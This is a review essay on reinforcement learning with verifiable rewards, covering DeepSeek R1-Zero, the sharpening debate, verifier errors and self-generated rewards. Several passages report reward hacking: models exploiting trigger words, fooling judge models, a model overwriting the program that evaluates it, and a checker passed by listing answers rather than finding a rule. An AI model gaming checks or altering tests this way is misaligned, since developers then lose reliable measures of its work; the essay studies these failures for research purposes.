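Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, tested Chollet's position on human traces against the new models a week after the preprint came out. In ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), he reported that R1-Zero scored 14% on ARC-AGI-1 and R1 scored 15.8%. R1-Zero was not fine-tuned on traces, so it should have scored well below R1 if human traces were essential for solving unfamiliar puzzles. Knoop also found little of the muddled writing that DeepSeek had described, at least on these puzzles.

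He concluded that models don't need fine-tuning on human-labelled traces to reason accurately and readably in areas with strong verification, but do need it to reason across a wider range of subjects. The first claim has held up well. It was also a large change from ARC Prize's account of o3 a month earlier, in which expert-labelled traces were a basic ingredient. The ARC scores are weak support for the claim, because both models failed about 85% of the puzzles and two models can get similar low scores for different reasons. The mathematics results are much better evidence.

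Knoop had little evidence for the second half. He pointed out that o1 did worse on professional law questions than on mathematics and logic, but o1's training was secret. DeepSeek's later figures give him some support. On MMLU-Pro, which includes law, history and health, R1-Zero scored 68.9%, while R1 reached 83.8% after fine-tuning on its first traces and a similar course of reinforcement learning. R1 also followed instructions much better. But Knoop treated fine-tuning and human labelling as the same thing, whereas a model had produced most of the reasoning that R1 imitated. The figures suggest that some fine-tuning helps a model use its reasoning more widely, but they don't show whether people have to write the examples.

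### What still came from people

R1-Zero's training used no human-written reasoning traces after pretraining. But according to the paper's supplement, the base model had already seen a significant volume of reasoning traces, because its pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the pretraining web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which left room for the objection that R1-Zero might have picked up its way of reasoning from o1.

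DeepSeek tested this with Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. The model was released in August 2024, a month before o1, so it could not have learned from o1's public outputs. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. On the 2025 exam, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) quotes a researcher who found the evidence "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning can produce very high performance.

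The test rules out o1 as the source, but no test on a model pretrained on human text could rule out the worked solutions that people have published in textbooks and forums for decades. Guo and colleagues' claim that their method removes the need for human-labelled traces holds for the traces that a developer would otherwise have to commission.

The quality of the base model matters a great deal. DeepSeek first tried the method on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither made meaningful progress on AIME. As their answers grew longer, they started to repeat themselves. DeepSeek succeeded only with models of 32 billion parameters or more, and concluded that the method needs a large model. But Qwen2-Math-7B improved, and it also has only 7 billion parameters. Alibaba had specialised it in mathematics, so training in the subject may partly make up for size. In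 Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), Nathan Lambert suspected that the method would fail on older base models, because the pretraining data of recent ones usually includes some questions with model answers.

People also supplied the problems. DeepSeek lists about 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them generated by programs. Each came with a reference answer or a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no good way to check them. The list may be incomplete. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 333,000 questions in total, which Guo and colleagues describe as 1.6 passes through the data. That would imply about 208,000 different problems, compared with the 80,000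 on the list.

An answer key takes much less work to write than a set of traces, since a competition problem that needs two pages of working may have a single number as its answer. But a model stops learning from a problem once it gets every attempt right, so a fixed set of problems eventually stops being useful. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed set with programs that generate puzzles of adjustable difficulty. Their method favours levels where the model sometimes succeeds but often fails. If the model solves a puzzle in 4 attempts out of 16, the puzzle scores 0.75, which is the model's failure rate, while a puzzle it always or never solves scores zero. On a dice puzzle, a model trained this way reached 71.8%, while the alternatives levelled off at 33.3%. People still have to write the generator and the rule that checks the answers, which is easy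 for a dice puzzle but hard for most other tasks.

### Did R1-Zero discover how to reflect?

Guo and colleagues believe that R1-Zero developed new ways of reasoning. During training its traces grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment", after a trace in which the model broke off, wrote that it was having an aha moment, and started again.

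Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, on 500 mathematics questions. The base model already wrote "wait" and "aha" and went back to check its work. R1-Zero did so more often, so reinforcement learning had made an existing behavior more common. However, R1-Zero's answers were not necessarily more accurate when it checked its work.

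The growing length of the traces is also weaker evidence than it seems. The form of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analyse divides an attempt's advantage by its number of tokens. Suppose that two wrong attempts both have an advantage of −0.58, and that one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token then receives −0.0058 in the short attempt and −0.00058 in the long one. Because this penalises each token less in a long wrong answer, the model learns to write longer answers when it is wrong. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting longer and accuracy did not fall.

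DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, at about the same point as the sharp rise in "wait". Guo and colleagues attribute the longer thinking "only" to the model's own adaptation and not to outside changes, which is hard to reconcile with their own account of what happened when they changed the limit.

Even a large rise in a model's score can overstate what it learned from reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular base model for reproducing R1-Zero, on five sets of mathematics problems. It averaged 38.2% when given only the question and 0.0% when the question was placed in DeepSeek's template. A researcher who trained the model with that template would see the score rise from zero and might conclude that reinforcement learning had taught it mathematics, when much of the rise only recovered performance lost to the template.

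### The case that training only sharpens

The most influential challenge came from Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did much better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

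A small example shows how this can happen. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is 99.9%. Now suppose training raises its chance on the first problem to 90% and lowers its chance on the second to zero. Pass@1 rises ninefold to 45%, and pass@128 falls to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

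Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use good reasoning it could already produce, which researchers call sharpening, but adds no new reasoning and often loses some. The base model also assigned reasonable probability to the traces that the trained models wrote, which supports this conclusion. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. But imitating a stronger model's traces did extend what a model could solve. DeepSeek had seen a similar contrast in its own tests, where a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and 72.6% after imitating examples produced with R1.

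### What pass@k can and cannot show

Pass@k is better at showing whether a model ever produces a right answer than whether it can reason its way there. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand or so random guesses would hit any given answer about 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the traces for some of the hardest questions that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such questions on GSM8K and for five of six on AIME, excluding an unclear case. This is reassuring, but it covers very few questions from AIME, where guessing matters most. Their programming results are more reliable because a program is unlikely to pass every test by luck.

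The measure also depends on how many attempts the researcher allows. A base model gives some tiny probability to every possible text, so with enough attempts it would solve any problem. Yue and colleagues reply that they needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number for a laboratory to run. That is fair for exam problems, but small improvements multiply over a long task. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. If training raises the rate to 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but training has turned a task it would almost never complete into one it completes regularly. Whether that counts as a new ability is largely a matter of definition.

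The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model can't solve a problem because every attempt failed. A model that solves a problem once in every 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so 256 failures show only that the model rarely solves the problem, if ever.

Even a genuine lead at 128 attempts is worth something only to a person with a verifier to pick out the right one.

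### Newer evidence

Work from 2026 suggests that both sides are partly right. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. A fair number became solvable during ordinary training, but as training continued, the model lost the ability to solve more and more other problems, which increasingly offset the gain. Some of the apparent gain must be chance, since the original model would probably have solved a few of these problems in another 256 attempts.

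A second experiment in the same paper is more convincing. The researchers sorted training problems by how often the model solved them in eight attempts, then trained on one group at a time. Training only on the group with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's level. Training on easier groups could lower it, and the drop tended to be larger for easier groups. This may explain much of what Yue and colleagues saw. Most of their mathematics models had trained on GSM8K and another standard set of school and competition problems. A modern base model can already solve many of these, so training on them mostly sharpens existing abilities and leads to few new ones.

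The order of training also seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a checkpoint from partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened what it could already do. They suspect that a model that has seen the solutions refines them and stops looking for alternatives. If so, written solutions may narrow what a model later finds for itself, as DeepSeek had guessed when it left them out of R1-Zero. But these results don't rule out a crossover beyond 32 attempts, since some of the base models in the Tsinghua experiments took the lead only after that point.

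*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies directly to Yue and colleagues, and its claim concerns training that introduces problems in a planned order. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) is closer to Yue and colleagues' view. It tests a way to preserve the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally, and finds that most of the benefit comes from not losing that ability. Extra attempts help most on these problems, so a developer who looks only at pass@1 could damage a model without noticing. The method preserves the base model's abilities but does not add new ones. To add them, the paper recommends other means, including imitation of stronger models, search and tools. Its evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

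*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models internally represent errors in arithmetic reasoning. Reinforcement learning changed what the models wrote but left these representations largely unchanged. That fits the sharpening view, but base models are already good at arithmetic, and a model might change more when trained on something harder.

Resolving this dispute would show how much of R1-Zero's reasoning came from human writing. Reasoning that training only sharpened came from the pretraining text, and so mostly from people, even though nobody wrote traces for this purpose. Any new ability came from trial and error against a verifier. The 2026 experiments show that training can add new abilities, at least in small models on mathematics, and that these come from problems the model can barely solve. On such problems the verifier has the fewest correct answers to reward,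 so accepting a single wrong one can have a large effect.

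## What happens in training when the verifier is wrong?

Random errors in a verifier mostly slow training down, even when they are common, but errors that the model can learn to trigger can ruin a training run even if they are rare at the start.

### How an error changes the reward

In an October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi find that errors enter training in four places. The reference answer may be wrong or incomplete. The program may extract the wrong text from the response, or the check itself may be faulty. In some programming tasks, the model can also alter the test files.

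They describe a verifier by two rates. The false-positive rate, *ρ*⁺, is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false-negative rate, *ρ*⁻, is the share of right answers it rejects. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − *ρ*⁻, and a wrong one earns *ρ*⁺. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the learning signal depends on the gap between the two:

*J* = 1 − *ρ*⁺ − *ρ*⁻

*J* is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

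In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the error rates of two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so *J*, the difference between the average rewards for right and wrong answers, was about 0.90. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. With the judge, a right answer earned 0.838 on average and a wrong one 0.336, so *J* was about 0.50.

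On hard problems the judge is worse than these figures suggest, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, *σ*. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that a right attempt's average advantage exceeds a wrong attempt's by *J*/*σ*. If a model solves a problem once in 20 attempts, this gap is about 4.6 with a perfect verifier, 4.3 with the rule-based checker and 1.0 with the judge. In 100 attempts, the judge would accept about 4 right answers and 32 wrong ones, so nearly nine in ten of the attempts it rewards would be wrong.

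This calculation assumes that a verifier's error rates are the same for easy and hard problems, but they may differ. One verifier in the survey, which worked without reference answers, rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter.

### How each kind of verifier errs

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers in unexpected formats. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that such checkers accept are right, but the checkers reject 7–14% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of right answers. An audit of widely used checkers tested four configurations, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a checker that wrongly accepts answers off by one whenever the reference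 is 10,000 or more.

Unit tests more often accept wrong programs, because they try only some of the possible inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects. An automated attacker got a repair known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Adding tests doesn't always help, because tests written by a language model were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the correct repair.

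Some of these errors are ordinary software bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes verifiers that run only the tests visible to the model, or that accept printed output as evidence that the code works. A program could pass the second kind just by printing the expected message.

Models used as judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of responses that contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. One judge accepted a response that was just a colon. An exception is a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

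With proof checkers, the weak point is the formal statement. An audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 defects, including statements that are impossible to prove or vacuous. For example, any claim about all whole numbers that are both even and odd is vacuously true, because no such numbers exist. Lean would correctly accept a proof of it, and the model would be rewarded for proving nothing of interest.

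Nearly all of these rates come from fixed sets of responses. During training, the responses change in whatever direction earns more reward.

### Random errors

The best-known evidence that training tolerates errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that every right attempt at those problems earned 0 and every wrong attempt earned 1. With no reversals, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With rewards reversed for 40% of the problems, it still reached 72.02%, but at 50% training failed.

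The *J* formula explains most of this. Reversing 40% of rewards makes both error rates 0.4, so *J* is 0.2. The questions with reversed rewards push the model the wrong way, but the other 60% outweigh them. At 50%, the two effects cancel and *J* is 0.

Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for the probability *p* that the model answers a problem wrongly:

d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

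Here *t* is training time and *η* is the learning rate. If *J* is positive, *p* falls towards zero, and noise in the verifier only slows the fall. If *J* is negative, *p* rises towards one. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up.

That holds only for unlimited training, and the delay can be very long, so a developer with a fixed budget can end up with a worse model. Late in training, *p* shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*² if the verifier never rejects a right answer, but only in proportion to 1/*t* if it sometimes does. Cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth would then take 100 times as long instead of 10 times. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' coding experiments, a model trained with *J* at 0.3 finished at about 15–16%, compared with 20.8% for clean rewards.

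*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation closes the gap. It trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K with artificial errors in the rewards, and the gap persisted as the number of attempts per question grew. The result doesn't refute the theory, because more attempts per question is different from longer training.

The harm also depends on how the errors are spread. Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on all attempts at a question together, arguing that errors in single attempts would do little harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on code in which errors in single attempts did more harm. Reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual attempts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The formula for advantages may explain this. If all eight attempts in a group are right and the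 verifier rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the error does no harm. If it rejects only one, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 although it is as good as the others. Lv and colleagues used a different algorithm, PPO, which does not compare attempts within a group like this.

A more serious reason for caution about the 72.02% is that Lv and colleagues also trained a model without checking its answers, rewarding only phrases such as "First, I need to". That model peaked at 70.21%, before its traces grew so long that they hit the length limit. Checking answers had therefore added only 5.6 points to the peak, and the 40% reversals removed 3.8 of them. Most of the climb from 5% needed no information about which answers were right.

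Other experiments on this benchmark have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that entirely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but memorisation is one possibility. Given the first 60% of each problem, this Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama was also much less tolerant of errors in Lv and colleagues' experiments, collapsing at 30% reversals, where *J* is still 0.4.

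### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a dataset that earlier researchers had used to show that a model can learn from answer keys that are 100% wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated the supposedly wrong answers, but 8 of the 20 that Zhu and Kang inspected were right. They then filtered the dataset using GPT-5 models and manual checks, and removed 16.4% of it.

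Zhu and Kang trained a model on the remaining answers, all of which were wrong as far as they could tell. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 and 10 points lower on AIME than a model trained on clean data, and did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Because the wrong answers included the model's own typical mistakes, it earned more reward from them than from correct answers, which made it more confident in those mistakes. With more than one attempt per problem, it did worse than before training. Several algorithms designed to handle noise did not help.

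An entirely wrong answer key is an extreme case, so Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them (62%). Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. The loss is substantial, though perhaps smaller than one would expect from so many errors.

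These results are compatible with Lv and colleagues' because these wrong keys repeatedly reward the same mistakes, whereas random reversals push the model in no consistent direction. The model still can't learn a trick that earns reward on new questions, so the damage grows gradually with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

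Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied what happens when such a trick exists. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always compute the right answer. They then built flaws into the verifier one at a time and trained two base models with each flaw. At the sampling settings used in training, Qwen3-1.7B started at 20.6% accuracy and OLMo3-7B at 16.2%.

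| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B after training | OLMo3-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

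Verifiers that rejected a particular format did little damage because the models learned to avoid that format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

Accepting near misses made training stall. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every attempt, so most advantages were zero. The models stopped improving but kept what they had learned.

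When a faulty verifier rewarded any response containing a particular word, the effect on the models' arithmetic depended on the word. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of the response and then did the arithmetic mostly correctly. Models rewarded for "python" began to write imitation Python code followed by a made-up output, and lost the ability to do the sums. Training had reinforced a whole style of response along with the word, and answers in that style were wrong.

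Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage a perfect verifier would give responses containing the trigger. It is negative if these responses are worse than usual. How often the trigger appears before training also matters. Two phrases tested on OLMo had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses before training, and accuracy fell to 2% as the model filled its responses with copies of the prompt, while "let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and the model reached 89% accuracy without ever exploiting it. Each phrase had one training run, so this pair is only an illustration, but a similar pattern held across about 50 phrases.

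The "python" result also shows the limits of the *J* formula. This verifier never rejects a right answer, so *J* can't fall below zero, and Rad and colleagues' equation predicts learning or, at worst, no change. But the equation assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. Here, a response with "python" always earned a reward, while ordinary working at first earned one about a fifth of the time. When Egashira and colleagues made the flaw work only half the time, the models no longer exploited it, presumably because ordinary working soon earned reward more often.

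A verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to its safety. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted near misses in only one direction, either too high or too low. It made fewer errors than the one that accepted both, but training went worse because the rewards pushed the model's answers in that direction.

### Reward hacking with real verifiers

Failures like those in the artificial arithmetic test also happen with flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a language model as judge in which 94.26% of the responses became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. *Gaia2* (2026), which describes a test environment for AI agents, reports a less obvious case. An agent in training learned to put strings of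 increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the judging model and led it to approve the actions. An additional check on the style of the actions stopped this.

According to the survey *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), some researchers think models inherit hacking from earlier training, while others think reinforcement learning amplifies it. Both explanations can be right. In one experiment in the survey, researchers first trained six models on traces, 1.2% of which contained hacking, and two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two of eight models that had seen no such traces also learned to hack. Imitating traces can thus supply the first few examples of hacking for a faulty verifier to reward.

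While developing R1, DeepSeek trained a model using a learned reward model that scored responses for helpfulness. Over roughly 700 training steps, the helpfulness scores rose, but the model being trained solved fewer problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Guo and colleagues call this reward hacking and attribute it to systematic biases in the reward model. That is plausible, but training for helpfulness could also have displaced programming skill. Human ratings of the same responses would be better evidence of whether the rising helpfulness scores were wrong.

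DeepSeek also gave up on process reward models for large-scale training, for three reasons. A single step in general reasoning is hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, Guo and colleagues write that a learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process. They still found such models good at ranking finished attempts, as Lightman and colleagues had. Ranking differs from training because it uses the verifier on a limited set of attempts, while training keeps changing the model in ways that raise the verifier's score.

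Later experiments mostly support DeepSeek's decision. Gupta and Joshi report that when one research group used a process reward model's scores as the final reward, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. In another experiment, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased the responses, which means much of the gain had come from wording. But "inevitably" is too strong, because the first group avoided the problem by consulting the process reward model only when every attempt at a question had failed.

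### The claim that verifiable rewards can't be gamed

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described the rewards in RLVR as "objective (non-gameable)" and said this allows developers to train for much longer. Gupta and Joshi cite similar views, including a survey's argument that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

The claim is close to true for short mathematical answers checked against a correct answer key. Rule-based checkers accept very few wrong answers, and a model can't easily trigger those errors, so DeepSeek had good reason to prefer rules for R1-Zero. But the reward still covers only the answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that a verifier that checked only outcomes was no better than chance at telling a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one.

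When a program checks something simpler than the task itself, a model can learn to pass the check without doing the task. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asks for a general rule to sort examples into groups. Its checker tests only whether the examples end up in the right groups, so even when it runs exactly as written, a model can pass by listing the members of each group instead of finding a rule. Models trained with RLVR did this, one of them on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

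A verifier also fails if the model can change the test. In one experiment, the small model Phi-4-mini learned to overwrite the program that evaluated it. It did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

Models don't exploit every flaw in a verifier. When a researcher trained a model with the incomplete tests of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, wrong programs that passed the tests raised its training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed its accuracy on other problems. These false positives did not become more common over 800 training steps. An incomplete test does little harm if no simple trick gets wrong programs past it.

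The longer training Karpathy describes is therefore risky outside the safest cases. The reward and the model's true performance began to diverge around step 250 in the logic experiment, and near step 450 on mathematics with a fine-tuned judging model. A short trial could miss both problems.

### Repairing and supplementing the verifier

A more accurate verifier often helps less than expected. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier that was far more accurate on a fixed test improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. When a verifier rejects too many right answers, developers can instead estimate how often this happens and adjust the rewards. Cai and colleagues' version sends about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. When the main verifier had an artificial flaw that made it reject certain formats, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. The correction failed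 on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, even when they supplied the true error rate, and only fixing the keys worked.

Developers can also look for loopholes before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* proposes fuzzing the verifier, or feeding it many strange or deliberately wrong outputs to see what it accepts. This takes far fewer resources than discovering a flaw after a long training run, but it finds only the flaws that the test outputs trigger. In another study, researchers tried to harden a judging model by training it to reject the strings that had fooled it. This prevented all eight of the collapses they had seen, but a new search found other strings that fooled the model 8.75–31% of the time.

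Another approach is to check a sample of responses more carefully during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives a correction that uses these audits and shows that it can reduce hacking while making answers more accurate. The tests used contextual bandits, which are simple decision problems, so we don't yet know how many audits a large language model would need.

Egashira and colleagues tried something similar by replacing the faulty verifier with the perfect one on some training steps. For flaws that had made training stall, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to reduce the stall to a delay. With the "python" flaw, the models still collapsed at that rate, and preventing collapse took the perfect verifier on every second step. Even then, in most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. Because the faulty verifier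 now accepted everything, all the useful learning came from the steps with the perfect one.

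## Can a model supply its own training signal?

The verifiers in the previous section mostly relied on an answer key or a set of tests. Since 2025, researchers have tried to train models without either, by computing the reward from the model's own outputs. This can raise scores almost as much as rewards based on correct answers do, at least for a while. These gains need explaining, because a model's own outputs contain no new information about which answers are right.

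### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the answer key with a majority vote. The model writes 64 attempts at each question, and a program extracts the final answers and treats the most common one as correct. An attempt receives a reward of 1 if it matches this answer and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates the model as usual. TTRL trains on the test questions themselves but does not use the official answers.

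With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama-3.1-8B gained less on MATH-500, from 48.6% to 63.7%.

Some of the gain probably had little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained a smaller Qwen model on each level separately. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 22.3% of the hardest. Because it did almost as badly on the easy problems as on the hard ones, it was probably failing at something other than mathematics, such as finishing within the token limit. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and the model solved 71.2% of these problems. On the hardest level it solved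 only 39.2%, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to a lack of prior knowledge.

On AIME, the majority vote picked the right answer only 37% of the time at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". If the right answer is 7 and eight attempts give 12, 12, 7, 3, 5, 9, 20 and 31, the vote wrongly picks 12. The last five attempts still correctly get zero reward, because they don't match 12.

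But lucky hits can't be the whole explanation. In this example, GRPO gives each attempt that answered 12 an advantage of +1.73 and the only right attempt −0.58. Five of the eight rewards are correct, but training still favors a wrong answer. In the terms of the previous section, the vote rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones, so *J* is negative. If TTRL works on questions like this, the improvement must come from training on other questions.

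TTRL still needs people to write the questions, and each question needs a short answer so that different attempts can match. Voting can't grade essays, because no two would be the same.

### Rewarding confidence

A confidence reward avoids the need for matching answers by using the probabilities that the model gives its own tokens. One version rewards low entropy, where entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

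and the sum runs over the possible next tokens. If the model is torn equally between two tokens, *H* is 0.69. If it gives one of them 90%, *H* is 0.33, so training for low entropy makes the model commit itself. Another version, self-certainty, rewards next-token probabilities that are far from uniform.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collects published results for Intuitor, a self-certainty method. Across six models, training with Intuitor produced between 76% and 111% of the improvement that training with true answers did. One model's score rose from 4.6% to 62.1% on two sets of mathematics problems, and a good deal of that gain probably came from learning how to present an answer.

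A model can raise its measured confidence without becoming more accurate. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards of this kind and found that they failed in different ways. A reward for the total probability of a response favours short responses, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 0.35, while a hundred have 0.00003. The model therefore learned to write very little. Rewards for low average entropy led it to repeat itself, since the next word of a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded most slowly.

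### Inventing the problems too

The methods described so far still depend on questions from people. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead trained one model both to propose problems and to solve them. Each problem is built from a short Python program, an input and the output. For example, given a program that doubles a number and adds 1, the model might have to predict the output for the input 3, which is 7, or find an input that gives 7. It might also have to write the program from a description and several pairs of inputs and outputs.

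Zhao and colleagues use one model as both proposer and solver. Python runs each proposed program twice to check that it works and that its output stays the same, then records that output as the reference answer. The model earns a reward of 1 for a correct solution. As proposer, it earns a reward equal to the solver's failure rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. Faro and colleagues later used the same rule to score their puzzles. The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a function that returns its input unchanged.

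After this training, Qwen2.5-7B's average on six mathematics tests rose from 27.5% to 38.4%, although it had trained only on programs. The average for a version specialised in code rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. Zhao and colleagues report that the code version's combined average for mathematics and coding was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model trained on human problems. But that earlier model started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. Absolute Zero averaged 46.8% when it also started from there, compared with 48.6% for the earlier model, so training on human problems still had a small advantage.

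Training the model to propose problems made only a small difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the overall average fell by just 1.4 points. Lucy Wingard and two teammates tried a small replication with a 3-billion-parameter model and one narrow type of problem. Accuracy rose by about 10 points, but this was a weak test of self-invented problems because the model could not format its proposals correctly for most of the run, and the solver practised instead on problems the team had generated beforehand.

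Absolute Zero's "zero data" refers to the reinforcement learning stage. The base model had learned from human text and code, people designed the three task types and the safety filters, and Python supplied every reference answer. Zhao and colleagues say the method still needs oversight, after a Llama model wrote in one trace that its aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

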